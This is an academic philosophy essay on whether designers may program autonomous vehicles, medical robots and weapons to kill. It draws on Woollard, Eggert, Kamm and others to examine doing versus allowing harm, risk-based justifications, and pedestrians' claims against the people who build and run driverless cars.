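Agatha's programmer knows exactly whom the machine will kill, but a robotaxi's designer does not, and Talbot and his co-authors think this difference can matter. They argue that certain kinds of uncertainty make it permissible to build a consequentialist robot, even if some acts are off limits for people. Francis and Karhu set out one version of this argument, which depends on uncertainty about whether a situation will ever arise.

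Suppose it is wrong to kill one person, no matter how many headaches that would cure. Talbot and his co-authors suggest that it might still be permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death on someone for a 0.01% chance of curing a billion headaches. If so, a designer might be free to program a machine to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, provided there is only a 0.01% chance that the machine will ever be in a position to do it.

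The argument assumes that the objection to imposing a risk of death shrinks faster than the risk does, while the reason to provide the benefit shrinks only in proportion to it. Let p be the probability that the situation arises, B the good of curing the headaches, and H(p) the strength of the objection to imposing a probability p of death. The designer may go ahead if pB is greater than H(p). If the objection also shrank in proportion to the risk, H(p) would equal p × H(1). The p would cancel out, and whatever is wrong to do for certain would also be wrong to program, however unlikely the situation is.

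Francis and Karhu find it surprising that reasons against harming should differ from reasons to benefit in this way. They point out that Lazar and Lee-Stronach's theory of decisions under risk allows killing to outweigh any number of lesser harms without assuming this difference. They also doubt that the argument covers many real designers. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting a certain kind of collision, and a company sells 100,000 cars, the chance that none of them ever meets one is only about 0.0045% (0.9999^100,000).

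The company should expect about ten such collisions. Yet if 100,000 owners each programmed one car, every owner could argue that their own car posed only a tiny risk, and about the same number of people would die. It is hard to believe that the number of people doing the programming affects whether these deaths are acceptable.

Francis and Karhu think that uncertainty about who will be harmed gives a designer a better defence. In their example, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, whose blood types are A, B and AB, lie unconscious with a rare disease. The disease will soon take one of three equally likely forms, the same form in all three patients. Each form is harmless to the patient whose blood type it matches and deadly to the other two. A medical robot can give a drug either to all three patients or to none. The drug would save the two who would otherwise die and kill the one who would otherwise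 live.

Once a doctor knows which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means knowingly killing a particular healthy patient to save two others, which most people would balk at. But irreversibly programming the robot to give the drug before anyone knows the form reduces each patient's chance of dying from two thirds to one third. Francis and Karhu conclude that it is permissible to program the robot to do what a well-informed doctor may not do.

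Critics can reply that the designer already knows enough to reject the drug, because a fully informed person would reject it whichever form the disease takes. Francis and Karhu answer by replacing the drug with three, each of which affects only one patient. Giving Ali his drug halves his risk of death and does nothing to the others. This is like operating on an unconscious cancer patient when the operation is much less likely to kill him than the cancer is. The same is true of Bianca's drug and Annabelle's, and giving all three has the same effect as giving the original drug. This is a good argument, though a critic might still object that only giving all three makes it certain that a drug will kill somebody.

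The conclusion is also less secure if someone can interrupt the robot. A nurse who learns which patient is about to die seems to have every reason to switch the robot off, and it would be irrational to install a program that we ought to override as soon as it matters. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to machines that nobody can override. Or, they suggest, fair programming might make it permissible to let the machine continue, just as a fair lottery can make it right to honour an unequal result.

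### From "I built what killed her" to "I killed her"

None of this helps Agatha's programmer, who picked the victim and made sure she would die. Talbot and his co-authors find it hard to see why building and deploying such a machine would be less wrong than killing her directly, because the programmer's intentional act is so clearly connected to her death. But this reasoning moves from designing to doing, a step Woollard thinks needs an argument.

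One argument comes from a case Quinn calls Rescue III. You are on a train that is taking you to save five people when you see a man trapped on the track ahead. You could stop the train, but by the time you had freed him it would be too late to save the five. Quinn thinks that if you let the train run on, you do harm to the man, even though you have not moved. You control the train and intend it to continue for the sake of the five, so you are complicit in what it does. By this standard Agatha's programmer, who has both control and a much worse intention, certainly does harm.

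Woollard doubts that control and intention determine whether what an object does counts as one's own doing. She imagines seeing a log roll down a hill towards her enemy. She could stop it by putting a large stone in its way, but she leaves it alone because she wants him to be hurt. Her behaviour may be wrong, but she seems to have allowed the harm rather than done it, so control and intention are not enough. They are not necessary either, since her frightened driver in the skidding car does harm without intending it.

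Even so, the inference from building to killing seems sound in Agatha's case. Woollard's log was already rolling when she saw it, whereas the programmer started the process that ends in Agatha's death. He resembles someone who posts a letter bomb. The bomber has killed the victim, not merely built the bomb, even though he is nowhere near when the envelope opens.

The step is much less secure if we change the machine. Suppose the programmer programs a robot to keep deaths to a minimum, and two years later it kills Agatha, whom he had never heard of, to save two strangers. Francis and Karhu point out that programming a car to brake for pedestrians, unlike braking once, gives the car a disposition, which it may act on many times or never. Likewise, this programmer has given the robot a disposition to kill in certain circumstances. That may be seriously wrong, but it is different from killing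 Agatha, and its wrongness presumably depends on how likely those circumstances were and what else he could have built.

Machine learning can make the connection looser still. *‘That’s just weird’* reports that when experts on autonomous vehicles were asked about cars that decide to kill, some wondered whether such a decision would really be the car's or its programmers'. Others thought it might come from the training data or the traffic environment instead of any human programmer. A designer may also simply leave something out. Woollard observes that Talbot and his co-authors discuss deliberately programming a machine to violate rights, and that it is unclear what they would say about failing to program it not to. An engineer might train a delivery robot for speed and never test what it does when somebody is standing in its way on a staircase. If it knocks a man down the stairs and he dies,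 she may well be culpably negligent, but it would be an exaggeration to say that she did what Agatha's programmer did.

The Agatha case shows that someone can commit murder with a machine. It doesn't show that everyone who builds a maximising machine is a killer, so the argument against building one needs another basis, such as a designer's duty not to expose people to certain risks or the claims of the people exposed to those risks.

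### The robot on the footbridge

In 2023 the philosopher Linda Eggert replaced the bystander in the footbridge case with a robot. She thinks it is wrong for a person to push the large man partly because using someone as a means treats him worse than killing him as a side effect, and partly because of something about the person who pushes. She compares hitting someone on the head with failing to catch a branch before it falls on his head. Hitting him is worse even if the injuries are equal, partly because of what it shows about the person who does it.

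If only moral agents can give rise to such agent-centred reasons, those reasons do not apply to the robot. The five lives might then outweigh any remaining objection, so that a robot may push the man even though no person may. Eggert calls this the problem of "perverting permissibility". It is especially awkward for whoever installs the robot, because it is hard to see why putting the robot on the bridge would be wrong if it may push the man, but also how people who may not push him themselves could be free to have a robot do it.

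The seriousness of the problem depends on how much of the wrong is agent-centred. If the wrong lay entirely in what happens to the man, it would make no difference who or what pushed him. If it is partly agent-centred, as Eggert thinks, the robot's push is less objectionable than a person's, but it could still be wrong. Someone might reasonably hold that saving five lives justifies neither push, but that the robot would need to save fewer lives than a person would for its push to be justified.

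The installer is a moral agent, so agent-centred reasons still apply to her. If she knows that the same man stands on the bridge every morning and programs the robot to push him when a trolley comes, she is using him just as if she pushed him herself. But suppose she programs the robot only to save as many people as possible, and it calculates that a heavy body will stop a trolley. She did not plan to use anybody, and the robot has no character that its plan could reflect badly on. Delegation then seems to remove much of the agent-centred objection, although she can still be at fault for not foreseeing what the robot might do.

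Johann Frick proposes a principle that would forbid both versions. As Francis and Karhu explain it, he treats a programmed machine as a surrogate for human agency. On his view, a procedure is permissible only if what it requires at each stage can be justified to each person at that time. In his example, a doctor can start an automatic process that chooses ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Frick thinks it would be wrong to start the process, even if the gamble were in every child's interest beforehand, because nobody could justify the killings to the ten once the lottery had picked them. Similarly, if a human being's push would be wrong because nobody could justify it to the man on the bridge, nobody could justify the robot's push to him either.

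Francis and Karhu reply that a machine's behaviour cannot be justified or unjustified; only people's decisions to program or deploy it can be. They test Frick's principle with a variation in which the doctor presses a button that immediately kills ten children at random. Researchers then experiment on the bodies, which none of the children had objected to. No later stage imposes a burden on an identified child, yet pressing the button seems just as wrong as starting the automatic process. They infer that if both are wrong, it is because there is something especially bad about killing children to use their bodies.

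This reply removes part of Eggert's puzzle. Eggert sets aside the question of what it would mean for an act to be permissible for a machine, and if Francis and Karhu are right, it would mean nothing. The robot's push would be neither permissible nor impermissible, so the installer's decision could not inherit permissibility from it. The installer would still need to defend that decision, and she might do so with the reasoning about the medical robot. Anyone equally likely to be any of the six people has a five-sixths chance of dying if the robot stands still and a one-sixth chance if it pushes.

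But Francis and Karhu claim only that such a benefit provides some justification, which is probably not enough. Hübner and White observe that, under certain conditions, it would be in everyone's interest beforehand to have a machine that selected healthy people and killed them for their organs. Most people would find such a machine abhorrent, and a robot that throws people off bridges seems wrong for much the same reason.

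### What a weapon intends

Whether the robot uses the man depends on whether a machine can intend anything. Eggert raises this difficulty with a pair of cases. A tactical bomber attacks an unjust enemy's weapons factory, foreseeing that some civilians nearby will die. A terror bomber deliberately attacks civilians to demoralise the enemy. Many people think terror bombing is worse even if the same number of civilians die, though philosophers disagree about whether intentions matter in this way.

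Suppose that an autonomous weapon kills some civilians and also destroys a factory. If it had malfunctioned, or if a hacker had turned it against innocent people, the destruction of the factory was a lucky side effect and does not justify the deaths. If its objective was to destroy the factory in a just cause, and it calculated that the deaths were unavoidable and proportionate, there is at least a possible justification. Eggert points out that we may be unable to tell which happened, because the weapon's decisions may be too opaque to explain. Even a full explanation might reveal only the weapon's objectives, which are perhaps not intentions.

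The lack of transparency may be easier to handle than Eggert suggests. A terror bomber's plan fails if the civilians have already left, whereas a tactical bomber is glad to find them gone. Engineers could run a weapon's software through the same simulated attack with and without civilians near the factory. If it attacks in both cases, it is probably not aiming at their deaths. If it attacks only when civilians are present, something is badly wrong, whatever we call its internal state. Such tests would show how the deaths figured in the weapon's planning. But the weapon would still not be cruel or callous, so whatever part of the wrong depends on an agent's character would still be missing.

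### Starting from the people at risk

Eggert suggests avoiding the problem by relying on reasons that do not depend on who or what does the harm. Engineers might give a weapon the rule "never kill civilians", because civilians have rights not to be harmed. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* takes the same approach more generally. It holds that, other things being equal, the demands that arise from a potential victim's autonomy and dignity apply to human beings and machines alike. The one difference it allows is that human beings need not sacrifice themselves for others, while machines presumably have no such right of self-preservation.

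This largely answers the footbridge problem. The man's claim against ending up under the trolley is as strong when a robot is behind him as when a person is. This leaves open whether a machine without duties can, strictly speaking, wrong him, but his claim gives designers a reason to build a robot that will not push him.

Such rules, though, must either ignore the distinctions that people draw or find some other way to draw them. "Never kill civilians" is stricter than the morality most people apply to human pilots, since it forbids tactical as well as terror bombing. A similar rule for trolleys, "never kill a bystander", would forbid the robot to push the man but also to pull the switch. To permit the switch and forbid the push, designers would need a rule about how the victim comes to die, such as whether his body stops the trolley. Eggert doubts that anyone could write this difference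 into an algorithm or that a machine could learn it from examples. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law ignores the difference too, but it forbids a robot either to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, so a robot on the footbridge breaks the law whatever it does.

Eggert also argues that the rules for weapons should be stricter than those for soldiers. A soldier who kills an innocent person because he is terrified or cannot see what is happening may have an excuse, and a machine cannot. But the conclusion doesn't seem to follow. We excuse people for doing what they should not have done, so the soldier's excuse implies that the rule against killing the innocent applied to him too. The excuse is a reason to blame him less, but it doesn't show that he was permitted to do something the machine may not do.

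Another of Eggert's arguments for restricting these machines concerns the people who delegate decisions to them. She thinks we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who can recognise moral reasons and want to do what is right. This is why, in her view, we would not appoint a psychopath as a judge. Deciding whom to kill plausibly requires such an agent, though sorting recycling does not. If so, it could be wrong to put a robot on the bridge even if it always made the right choice. Eggert treats this as one reason among others, and it would be hard to treat it as decisive. If a robot reliably prevented many deaths, the people it would save could fairly ask why they should die so that a moral agent could make the decision instead.

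No passenger appears in any of these cases. The reason the machine may not kill Agatha must lie in what its programmer may do or what Agatha can claim, and the limits on the robot and the weapon likewise come from designers, operators and potential victims. Restricting the passenger thesis to machines that carry people would not solve the problem. Suppose that Agatha's killer programs a robotaxi to run her down while a stranger is asleep in the back. The stranger's presence makes the killing no less wrong, and what he may do does not explain why it is wrong. The human thesis can explain this, because the programmer's duty not to kill and Agatha's right to live are both principles about human beings.

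## A car that can reach the hospital only by killing a pedestrian

In her 1996 book *Morality, Mortality*, Frances Kamm imagined an ambulance that drove itself. Nyholm describes the case as a choice between two programs. Under one, the ambulance always gets dying patients to the hospital as quickly as possible, even if it has to crash into pedestrians on the way. Under the other, it never crashes into pedestrians to get there faster. Kamm asked whether anyone could ever justify the first program.

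The ambulance, unlike the robot on the footbridge, has passengers whose lives depend on what it does. So if principles about passengers ever settle how a machine may act, they should do so in this case.

Woollard discusses two simpler cases, with one life on each side. In Hospital Trolley, a driver taking a passenger to hospital by trolley finds an innocent person trapped on the track ahead. If the driver stops, the delay will kill the passenger, but if the driver carries on, the trolley will crush the trapped person. In Hospital Driverless Car, a car with no driver is on a very narrow road with a pedestrian trapped in front of it. It has time to stop but no room to swerve, and the passenger will again die if it stops. Woollard's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* describes this second case as a version of one of Kamm's.

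Woollard thinks that both vehicles must stop, and that any ethics of driverless cars that let the car crush the pedestrian would be "utterly implausible". This seems right, and counting deaths can't explain it, because one person dies either way. Minimising harm alone would give no reason to stop rather than drive on, and might even favour driving on if the passenger were twenty and the pedestrian eighty.

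The hospital cases are not trolley problems in Kamm's sense. According to Nyholm, Kamm argued in a 2020 paper on the "uses and abuses" of the trolley problem that philosophers carefully built its cases to isolate particular distinctions. A central question is what a bystander may do when several equally innocent people face an immediate threat and saving some of them would involve killing others. Many imagined crashes with driverless cars don't raise that question, and Nyholm reports that Kamm also sees important differences between her interest in the ambulance and the ethics of real cars. In the hospital cases there is no bystander, and the passenger is dying of his injuries, not threatened by a vehicle. The only question is whether his need to reach the hospital could justify running over a person in the way.

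### Would everyone vote for an ambulance that never stops?

The best argument for Kamm's first program appeals to what people would choose before they knew whether they would be patients or pedestrians. In an invented example, a town has 100,000 residents, and twenty times a year an ambulance carrying three critically ill people meets somebody who cannot get out of its way. If the ambulances always stop, sixty patients die each year. If they never stop, twenty pedestrians die. If all residents are equally likely to be among these patients or pedestrians, each has a 0.06% yearly risk of dying under the first policy and a 0.02% risk under the second. It seems that every resident should vote for ambulances that never stop.

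The argument works only if there are more patients than pedestrians. If each ambulance carries only one patient, as in Woollard's cases, twenty people die each year under either policy and nobody gains by the change. It also works only if everyone shares the risks. Suppose all the pedestrians come from the 10,000 residents who live in the streets around the hospital, while the patients come from the whole town. If ambulances never stopped, these 10,000 people would avoid a 0.06% risk of dying as patients but face a 0.2% risk of being killed as pedestrians. The other 90,000 would avoid the same risk as patients without taking on a new one. They might well win the vote, but the people living near the hospital would have an obvious complaint.

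Even where the risks are equal, philosophers disagree about what is permissible. Francis and Karhu report that Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller seem happy to accept that an act is permissible whenever it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill disagree. In their variation on Kamm's case, a community fits its ambulances with an AI-controlled braking system. Once it is installed, nobody can prevent an ambulance from running over an innocent pedestrian when a greater number of patients would die if it stopped. They find installing the system intuitively wrong. Francis and Karhu take no side.

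Kamm's wider theory suggests one reason to resist the policy. Woollard describes inviolability as central to Kamm's account of why killing is worse than letting die. A person is inviolable, roughly, to the extent that others may not harm her just because doing so would do more good. Residents of a town whose ambulances never stop are more likely to live through the year, but an ambulance is now allowed to run over any of them when that would save more lives. A resident could reasonably think that the added safety isn't worth this, or that the town has no right to make that choice for her.

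A policy can also be in somebody's interest without her having agreed to it. Even a resident who voted for the policy may change her mind when her foot is stuck in a drain and the ambulance is coming. We let a patient who has signed a consent form refuse the operation at the last moment. The resident's neighbours could answer that she has benefited from the policy for years, and that an agreement people could leave as soon as it put them in danger would protect nobody. That is a serious answer, but it applies only to people who agreed, which excludes a child or a visitor from the next town.

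The ambulance's defenders can't use Francis and Karhu's best argument for their medical robot, which divided the treatment into a separate drug for each patient. Each drug is defensible to the patient it affects. If the ambulance policy is divided in the same way, one part of it is that ambulances will not stop when Dana, a resident, is in the road. That part is bad for Dana and good only for other people. Her own odds improve only because ambulances will run over her neighbours. Each part of the policy therefore sacrifices one resident to the rest.

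Critics might instead raise the objection from full information, as they could against the robot. They would say the town should reject the policy now because it knows it would be wrong to run over the pedestrian, whoever she turned out to be. Francis and Karhu think people with ordinary moral views can't rely on the principle behind this objection, which the philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve call the Principle of Full Information. Most of us would prevent one death rather than millions of headaches, yet the extra traffic from delivering aspirin is bound to kill somebody eventually. Anyone who held both the principle and this ordinary judgement would have to stop delivering aspirin for headaches, and hardly anyone believes we should.

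The same difficulty arises for real ambulances. They drive fast and will predictably kill a few people, and we accept this because they save many more. One reply, that a speeding ambulance kills only people it couldn't have stopped for, is weak because Mogensen and MacAskill's ambulance can't stop either once the community has installed the system, and in both cases people made the relevant decision well in advance. A better reply is that a town can let its ambulances speed and still require them to avoid everyone they can, so that the deaths happen despite a precaution. Under Kamm's first program, by contrast, the ambulance detects a person, has enough road left to brake, and carries on because somebody decided that it should.

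In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen looks for a position between judging moral principles by people's prospects beforehand and judging them by what happens to people. Judging by prospects alone leads to objectionable rules and gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who someone is. Judging only by outcomes has counterintuitive results when a society imposes risks on its members. For example, it might forbid ordinary driving, since one person's death is a weightier objection than anybody's inconvenience. Suikkanen proposes to count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. The trapped pedestrian could then object to her death even though the gamble had been in her favour, but the other residents could object to living with a higher risk. Which objection is stronger seems to depend on whether killing someone is worse than failing to save her, and if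 so why.

### What belongs to the pedestrian

Woollard's explanation begins with what it takes for something to belong to a person. My laptop isn't really mine if anyone may use it whenever they like, or if I have to type up strangers' documents on it whenever this would help them more than it would burden me. Likewise, for my body to be mine, others must generally keep off it, and I must generally be free not to use it to help them.

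Woollard describes the constraint against doing harm and the permission to allow harm as protections against two kinds of imposition. The constraint protects us from causal imposition, which happens when one person's behaviour substantially affects what belongs to someone else against their wishes. The permission protects us from normative imposition, which happens when one person's needs require someone else to make their body or belongings available for that person's use. She thinks we may have to make substantial sacrifices in an emergency that involves us personally, but that a body at other people's disposal most of the time would not belong to the person living in it.

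To tell doing harm from allowing it, she traces the facts that connect someone's behaviour to the harm. A fact is "substantial" if it is fit to be part of the sequence that leads to the harm, and not just a condition for that sequence to continue. Positive facts are substantial, but a negative fact is substantial only if it goes against what everyone takes for granted. When Bob, the man with the snakebite, pushes the boulder, it rolls and hits Victor, so an unbroken chain of substantial facts connects the push to Victor's death. When Bob merely drives past, his only connection with the death is that his car was not in the boulder's path. Nobody takes it for granted that a car will be there, so this fact is not substantial, and Bob has allowed harm rather than done it.

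In the hospital cases, the vehicle would crush the pedestrian's body, which is about as clear a causal imposition as there could be. Stopping the vehicle doesn't give the pedestrian the use of it. He doesn't need a lift or anything else the passenger owns, and asks only that the car not go through the place where he is. By contrast, a second injured person who calls from the side of the road and wants the car to turn back and take her to a different hospital is asking to use the passenger's car. The passenger could fairly refuse her if the detour would kill him.

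If the car stops, the passenger dies of his injuries rather than being killed by the car, and he was never entitled to a journey that could continue only by killing someone. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, which also traces such cases to Kamm, supports this with a human driver, Maria, who will die unless she soon reaches a hospital. Wilfred is stuck on a narrow bridge that she has to cross. Running him over seems impermissible, and a bystander may intervene to stop her. In a companion case, where Maria can save herself or help Wilfred but not both, nobody may force her to help. If a stranger may stop Maria even though she will then die, it is hard to see what complaint a passenger could have against engineers who build a car that stops itself.

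### Who does the harm when nobody is driving?

Woollard's theory is about people imposing on one another. When the only person in the car is lying unconscious on the back seat, it isn't obvious that anyone is imposing on the pedestrian, so we need to explain why the car must still stop.

A conscious passenger with an emergency stop button may act through the car, as Quinn thinks the traveller in Rescue III acts through his train. If the passenger sees the pedestrian, could press the button, and leaves it alone because he wants to live, he has control of the car and intends it to go on. Woollard's rolling log example is a reason to doubt that control and intention are always enough for doing harm, but the log was not carrying her anywhere. This passenger is having the car carry him over somebody, so he seems to do harm.

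An unconscious passenger, by contrast, has no control and no intentions. He also differs from Woollard's frightened driver in the skidding car, because nobody treats a taxi as an extension of a sleeping passenger's body. But it would be absurd to build a car that stopped for pedestrians only while its passenger was awake.

A defender of the passenger thesis could fall back on a conditional claim, that the car may do only what its passenger would be permitted to do if he were driving. This gives the right answer, because he would have to stop. But if the car instead carried a donated kidney that a patient in the hospital needed by noon, it would have no passenger and would still have to stop. The natural explanation is the same for both journeys and doesn't depend on who or what is inside. The conditional claim works only because any driver would have to stop, since pedestrians can demand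 that of everyone.

Perhaps, then, the people who make or run the car act through it. Woollard discusses Nyholm's proposal that a machine whose settings people can adjust and which they can switch off is best understood as a subordinate partner in a collaboration, and that the people in charge are responsible for what it does. For a robotaxi, those people would more likely be its operators than its passenger. Woollard points out that the proposal works only if people really have that sort of control. An operator watching forty cars may not have it, because they may not know that the pedestrian exists.

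The designer needn't know this to be at fault. If she writes a rule that makes the car carry on when stopping would endanger its passenger, a chain of substantial facts leads from her work to the pedestrian's death. Woollard's theory also seems to cover a designer who omits any rule about braking for people. The omission is a negative fact, but it could be substantial because people take for granted that a car on a public road will brake for someone in front of it. The designer would then count as doing harm, although this might be less wrong than deliberately writing the lethal rule.

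So the designer's duty explains a good deal, but it doesn't explain why she must make the car stop rather than save its passenger, who may have paid for the car. To explain that, we have to mention the pedestrian, which suggests that the explanation doesn't end with the designer's duty.

Woollard is more interested in the convention of treating the car itself as an agent. She argues that this would legitimately extend what we already do, since our practice of counting a driver as doing whatever harm her car does may be partly a convention that we no longer notice because it is so familiar. She thinks that once we adopt the convention of treating the car as an agent, the constraint really applies to it.

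She also explains why we couldn't extend the constraint to everything. A claim against a rain cloud would be meaningless. If it instead meant that other people must keep the rain off us, it would give us authority over their bodies and belongings as well as our own. Treating driverless cars as agents avoids both problems, because people can make cars comply without sacrificing their bodies.

This is a plausible account of how a society might settle difficult cases, such as who counts as doing harm when an owner has altered the car's software, but a less plausible explanation of why the car must stop. If the first driverless car had met a trapped pedestrian before anybody had adopted a convention, it would have been no more acceptable for the car to crush him. Woollard herself treats the verdict as fixed and recommends conceiving of the car's behaviour in a way that fits it. The verdict must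 therefore rest on something that existed before the convention.

The pedestrian already has a claim over his own body, whether the car is carrying a driver, a sleeping passenger or a box of ice. Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White take a similar approach in their 2018 paper *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, drawing on Foot's distinction between negative and positive rights and Thomson's emphasis on people's claims. They argue that an adequate crash algorithm should distinguish people who are involved in a dangerous situation from those who are not, rather than only minimise harm. The man trapped in the road has a negative right not to be crushed, while the passenger has at most a positive right to help in reaching the hospital.

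But a claim has to be against someone. If a boulder that nobody had set in motion were rolling towards the same man, he could ask passers-by to help, but he couldn't demand that the boulder stop. The car is different because people designed it, approved it and sent it down his road, and they could have made it stop for him. His claim is against them. It explains why the designer has her duty, why operators and regulators have duties of their own, and why a convention that left him unprotected would be a bad one. These are all principles about human beings, so the case doesn't count against the human thesis. It does count against the passenger thesis, because the passenger's interests are as strong as a person's interests can be and still don't settle what the car may do.

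### Wronged, or only unlucky?

Suppose the car doesn't stop and the pedestrian dies. We want to say that this violated his rights. On the usual view, though, violating a right requires breaching a corresponding duty, and the car has no duties. If a designer was careless, we can say that she breached hers. But suppose the company tested the car thoroughly and the regulator inspected it properly, and then low sun on a wet road led the car to classify the man as a patch of spilt sand. Eggert worries about cases like this, where we may be unable to trace the harm to any human being's breach of duty. She calls the car's condition "agency without duties" because the car acts with considerable independence from people but lacks the duties that normally come with it. She considers three ways of describing what happened to the victim.

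The simplest view is that the pedestrian had bad luck, like someone caught in a landslide or attacked by a shark. Eggert rejects this because being hit by a driverless car seems unlike being hit by either a reckless driver or a trolley set rolling by the wind. She also points out that transgressing someone's rights has consequences, such as owing him compensation, and she doesn't want these to disappear just because a machine was driving.

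Her point about compensation is weaker than it looks. As she says when discussing accountability, people can owe compensation for harms they are not morally responsible for, for instance because they caused or benefited from them. The pedestrian's family could therefore have a good claim to compensation even if nobody violated his rights. Her comparison with the wind is more persuasive. Unlike the wind, this car is there because people chose to put it on the road, knowing that cars of its kind would sometimes hit someone.

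Eggert's second option is to separate violating a right from breaching a duty. Thomson's account of self-defence in *The Realm of Rights* does this by allowing that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. If so, we can say that the car violated the pedestrian's right not to be killed without first finding a guilty engineer. Jeff McMahan objects that falling boulders and charging tigers can't be subject to moral constraints, and so can't violate rights. Eggert is attracted to Thomson's view because it would give the victims of machines strong claims to redress, but suspects that McMahan's objection defeats it. We would need a new category of agent that could violate duties but not meaningfully fulfil them.

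McMahan seems to be right about the boulder, and Woollard's remarks about rain clouds help to explain why. A right against a boulder would place a demand on something that couldn't comply. A car can comply in the sense that it can brake, but only because engineers can make it brake, and a right that they do so is a right against them. Thomson's view is attractive because it keeps our attention on the victim, whose claim doesn't weaken when the thing that hits him has no mind. We can accept that point without saying that the car violated a right.

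The third option is to build machines that behave as if they had duties. Eggert bases it on John Searle's thought experiment about a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. In a version she takes from Mahi Hardalupas, the person in the room uses a moral rulebook to give out moral decisions. A car built like this would stop for pedestrians just as a conscientious driver does. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because fulfilling a duty involves knowing that you have it and which alternatives you are giving up. Moral agents also care about getting the decision right, and are troubled when every option sacrifices somebody.

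The pedestrian would presumably accept a car that only follows rules, since whether it is troubled makes no difference to him as long as it brakes. The proposal is therefore good engineering, and roughly what he can demand of the car's makers. But it doesn't show that the car wrongs him if it fails to stop, because the car would only have behaved as if it were breaching a duty, and that wrongs nobody.

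Putting the car on the road did not violate the rights of the man it mistook for sand if the people responsible took every precaution he could reasonably have demanded, and if the benefits of such cars justified exposing him to the small risk that remained. In that respect he is like someone killed by a careful driver whose well-maintained brakes fail. But calling his death mere bad luck would be misleading, because other people took the risk for their own purposes and he was the one killed. They owe his family something that nobody owes the family of a man struck by lightning, even if it isn't an admission of guilt.

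Eggert suggests that we may need a new category alongside doing and allowing harm, which she calls "autonomising". It might carry the same moral weight as doing harm, though we would still distinguish, as we do when someone merely allows a harm, between what we do and what happens. The idea could help describe the company's position in the case of the spilt sand, where the company did more than let the death happen but didn't run the man over as a driver would have done. If there is such a category, it describes something people do when they hand a decision to a machine, so a principle about when they may do it would be about people.

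## An empty car that could stop a fatal crash

Robotaxis do a large part of their driving with nobody inside. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove about 86 million miles in California between August 2023 and December 2025. Abdelhalim found in *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (2026) that only about 54% of those miles had a passenger on board. The share started at 36% and levelled off at 55 to 57% from mid-2025. On the other miles, the car was either on its way to pick up a customer or, in the words of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), "neither carrying passengers nor en route to picking up a passenger".

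Newer figures are similar. Platform Aeronaut, a website that tabulates filings with the regulator, shows about 28.1 million miles for April to June 2026. About 11.6 million of them, or 41%, had no passenger, including 7.4 million when the car wasn't on its way to pick one up. These are minimum totals, because some figures in the filings are blacked out. A car without passengers isn't always empty, because the CPUC doesn't count a company's own staff as passengers and some of the earlier filings include cars with a human driver. Even so, robotaxis almost certainly drive millions of miles a month with nobody in them.

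In the hospital cases, the passenger had his life to lose, but an empty car has no passenger, and a case from Keeling shows why this matters. A motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd of pedestrians on the pavement. If a driverless car brakes, he will slide into them and they will die. If it accelerates into him, he will die but they will be unharmed. Keeling thinks the car may brake. He uses the case, like the surgeon's, to show that avoiding harm is not all that matters. He doesn't mention whether anyone is in the car, but Woollard supposes that it is empty.

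On the passenger thesis, what a car may do follows from principles about its passengers, but this car has no passengers. If nothing follows from those principles when the car is empty, there is no moral truth about what it may do, and there would be nothing wrong with an empty robotaxi driving over a child on a crossing. Yet if its last passenger had stayed in his seat a minute longer, the car would have had to brake for the same child. It is hard to see how his presence could make that difference.

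If an empty car may do anything because it has no passenger whom morality forbids to do anything, then it may ignore the motorcyclist and drive into the crowd itself. When a car has no passengers, any claim about all of them is true, just as all the coins in an empty purse are gold. So if a car may do whatever all its passengers may do, an empty car may do anything. By the same logic, if a car must do whatever all its passengers must do, the empty car has contradictory duties, because it must both brake and accelerate.

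A defender of the thesis could ask what a passenger would have to do if one were driving. This question gave the right answer in the hospital cases, but it probably gives the wrong one here. We would excuse an imagined driver from intervening partly because he might be injured in the collision and would have to live with having killed a man. Neither reason applies to an empty car. If the defender imagines a passenger who has nothing to lose and doesn't mind killing, the question is no different from asking what the car should do.

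Appealing to the customer the car is going to fetch doesn't help either. She might be in the crowd on the pavement, and on well over half of the passengerless miles in the 2026 figures, the car isn't going to fetch anyone. The defender could restrict the thesis to cars with somebody inside, but this would leave out about two miles in every five.

### Too demanding on whom?

Keeling says it would be too demanding to require the car to kill the motorcyclist. Woollard thinks he concludes this too quickly. A requirement can be too demanding only if it is too demanding for someone. If the objection were that the motorcyclist has a right not to be killed, it would be strange to express it by saying that the rule is too demanding for the car. Woollard does think it would be too demanding to require a human driver to kill the motorcyclist, even if she may do so. A requirement on the car is a rule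 about its design, so we have to look at how the rule would burden people.

If people disagree about whether hitting the motorcyclist is permissible, a programmer who wrote the rule could face a serious risk of being held legally responsible for an unjust killing. The rule may also be hard to implement, since a car trained to drive into skidding motorcyclists might sometimes hit one who was only leaning into a bend. Woollard cites the philosophers Basl and Behrends, who point out that training a car for such rare cases can take substantial resources and make other parts of the system worse. These are good reasons against the rule, but a legislature could remove the first by settling the law, and engineers could remove the others by improving the software.

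A rule that the car must intervene may still seem to burden its designers, who have to make it do so. Woollard replies that they already have to make the car respond ethically to such situations, so this rule requires no more work, as such, than a rule that it must not intervene. That seems right about effort, but the rule might still trouble an engineer's conscience. She might refuse to write software that drives a car into a living man, as some doctors refuse to perform procedures that the law permits, and legal immunity would not change her mind. But her company could give the work to someone who doesn't object, so her refusal is a reason to excuse her from the work, not to leave the rule out.

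Owners could lose a car and might also face a lawsuit. Woollard thinks people have a much weaker permission to withhold their property than to withhold their bodies, and that its limits depend more on convention. Societies already attach conditions to using the roads. She thinks it would not be too demanding to add a requirement that driverless cars minimise traffic deaths whenever possible, provided that people agree that intervening is permissible, the law protects those involved and the technical problems are manageable.

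Taken literally, this condition seems too broad, because it might require an empty robotaxi to spend every night parked across a dangerous junction. According to Abdelhalim, Waymo's cars waited about 18 minutes on average between trips at the end of 2025, which would leave a good deal of time for any rescues the condition required. It would be more reasonable to limit the condition to emergencies that the car happens to meet. Owners could still run a business, much as people who must help in an emergency can otherwise get on with their lives.

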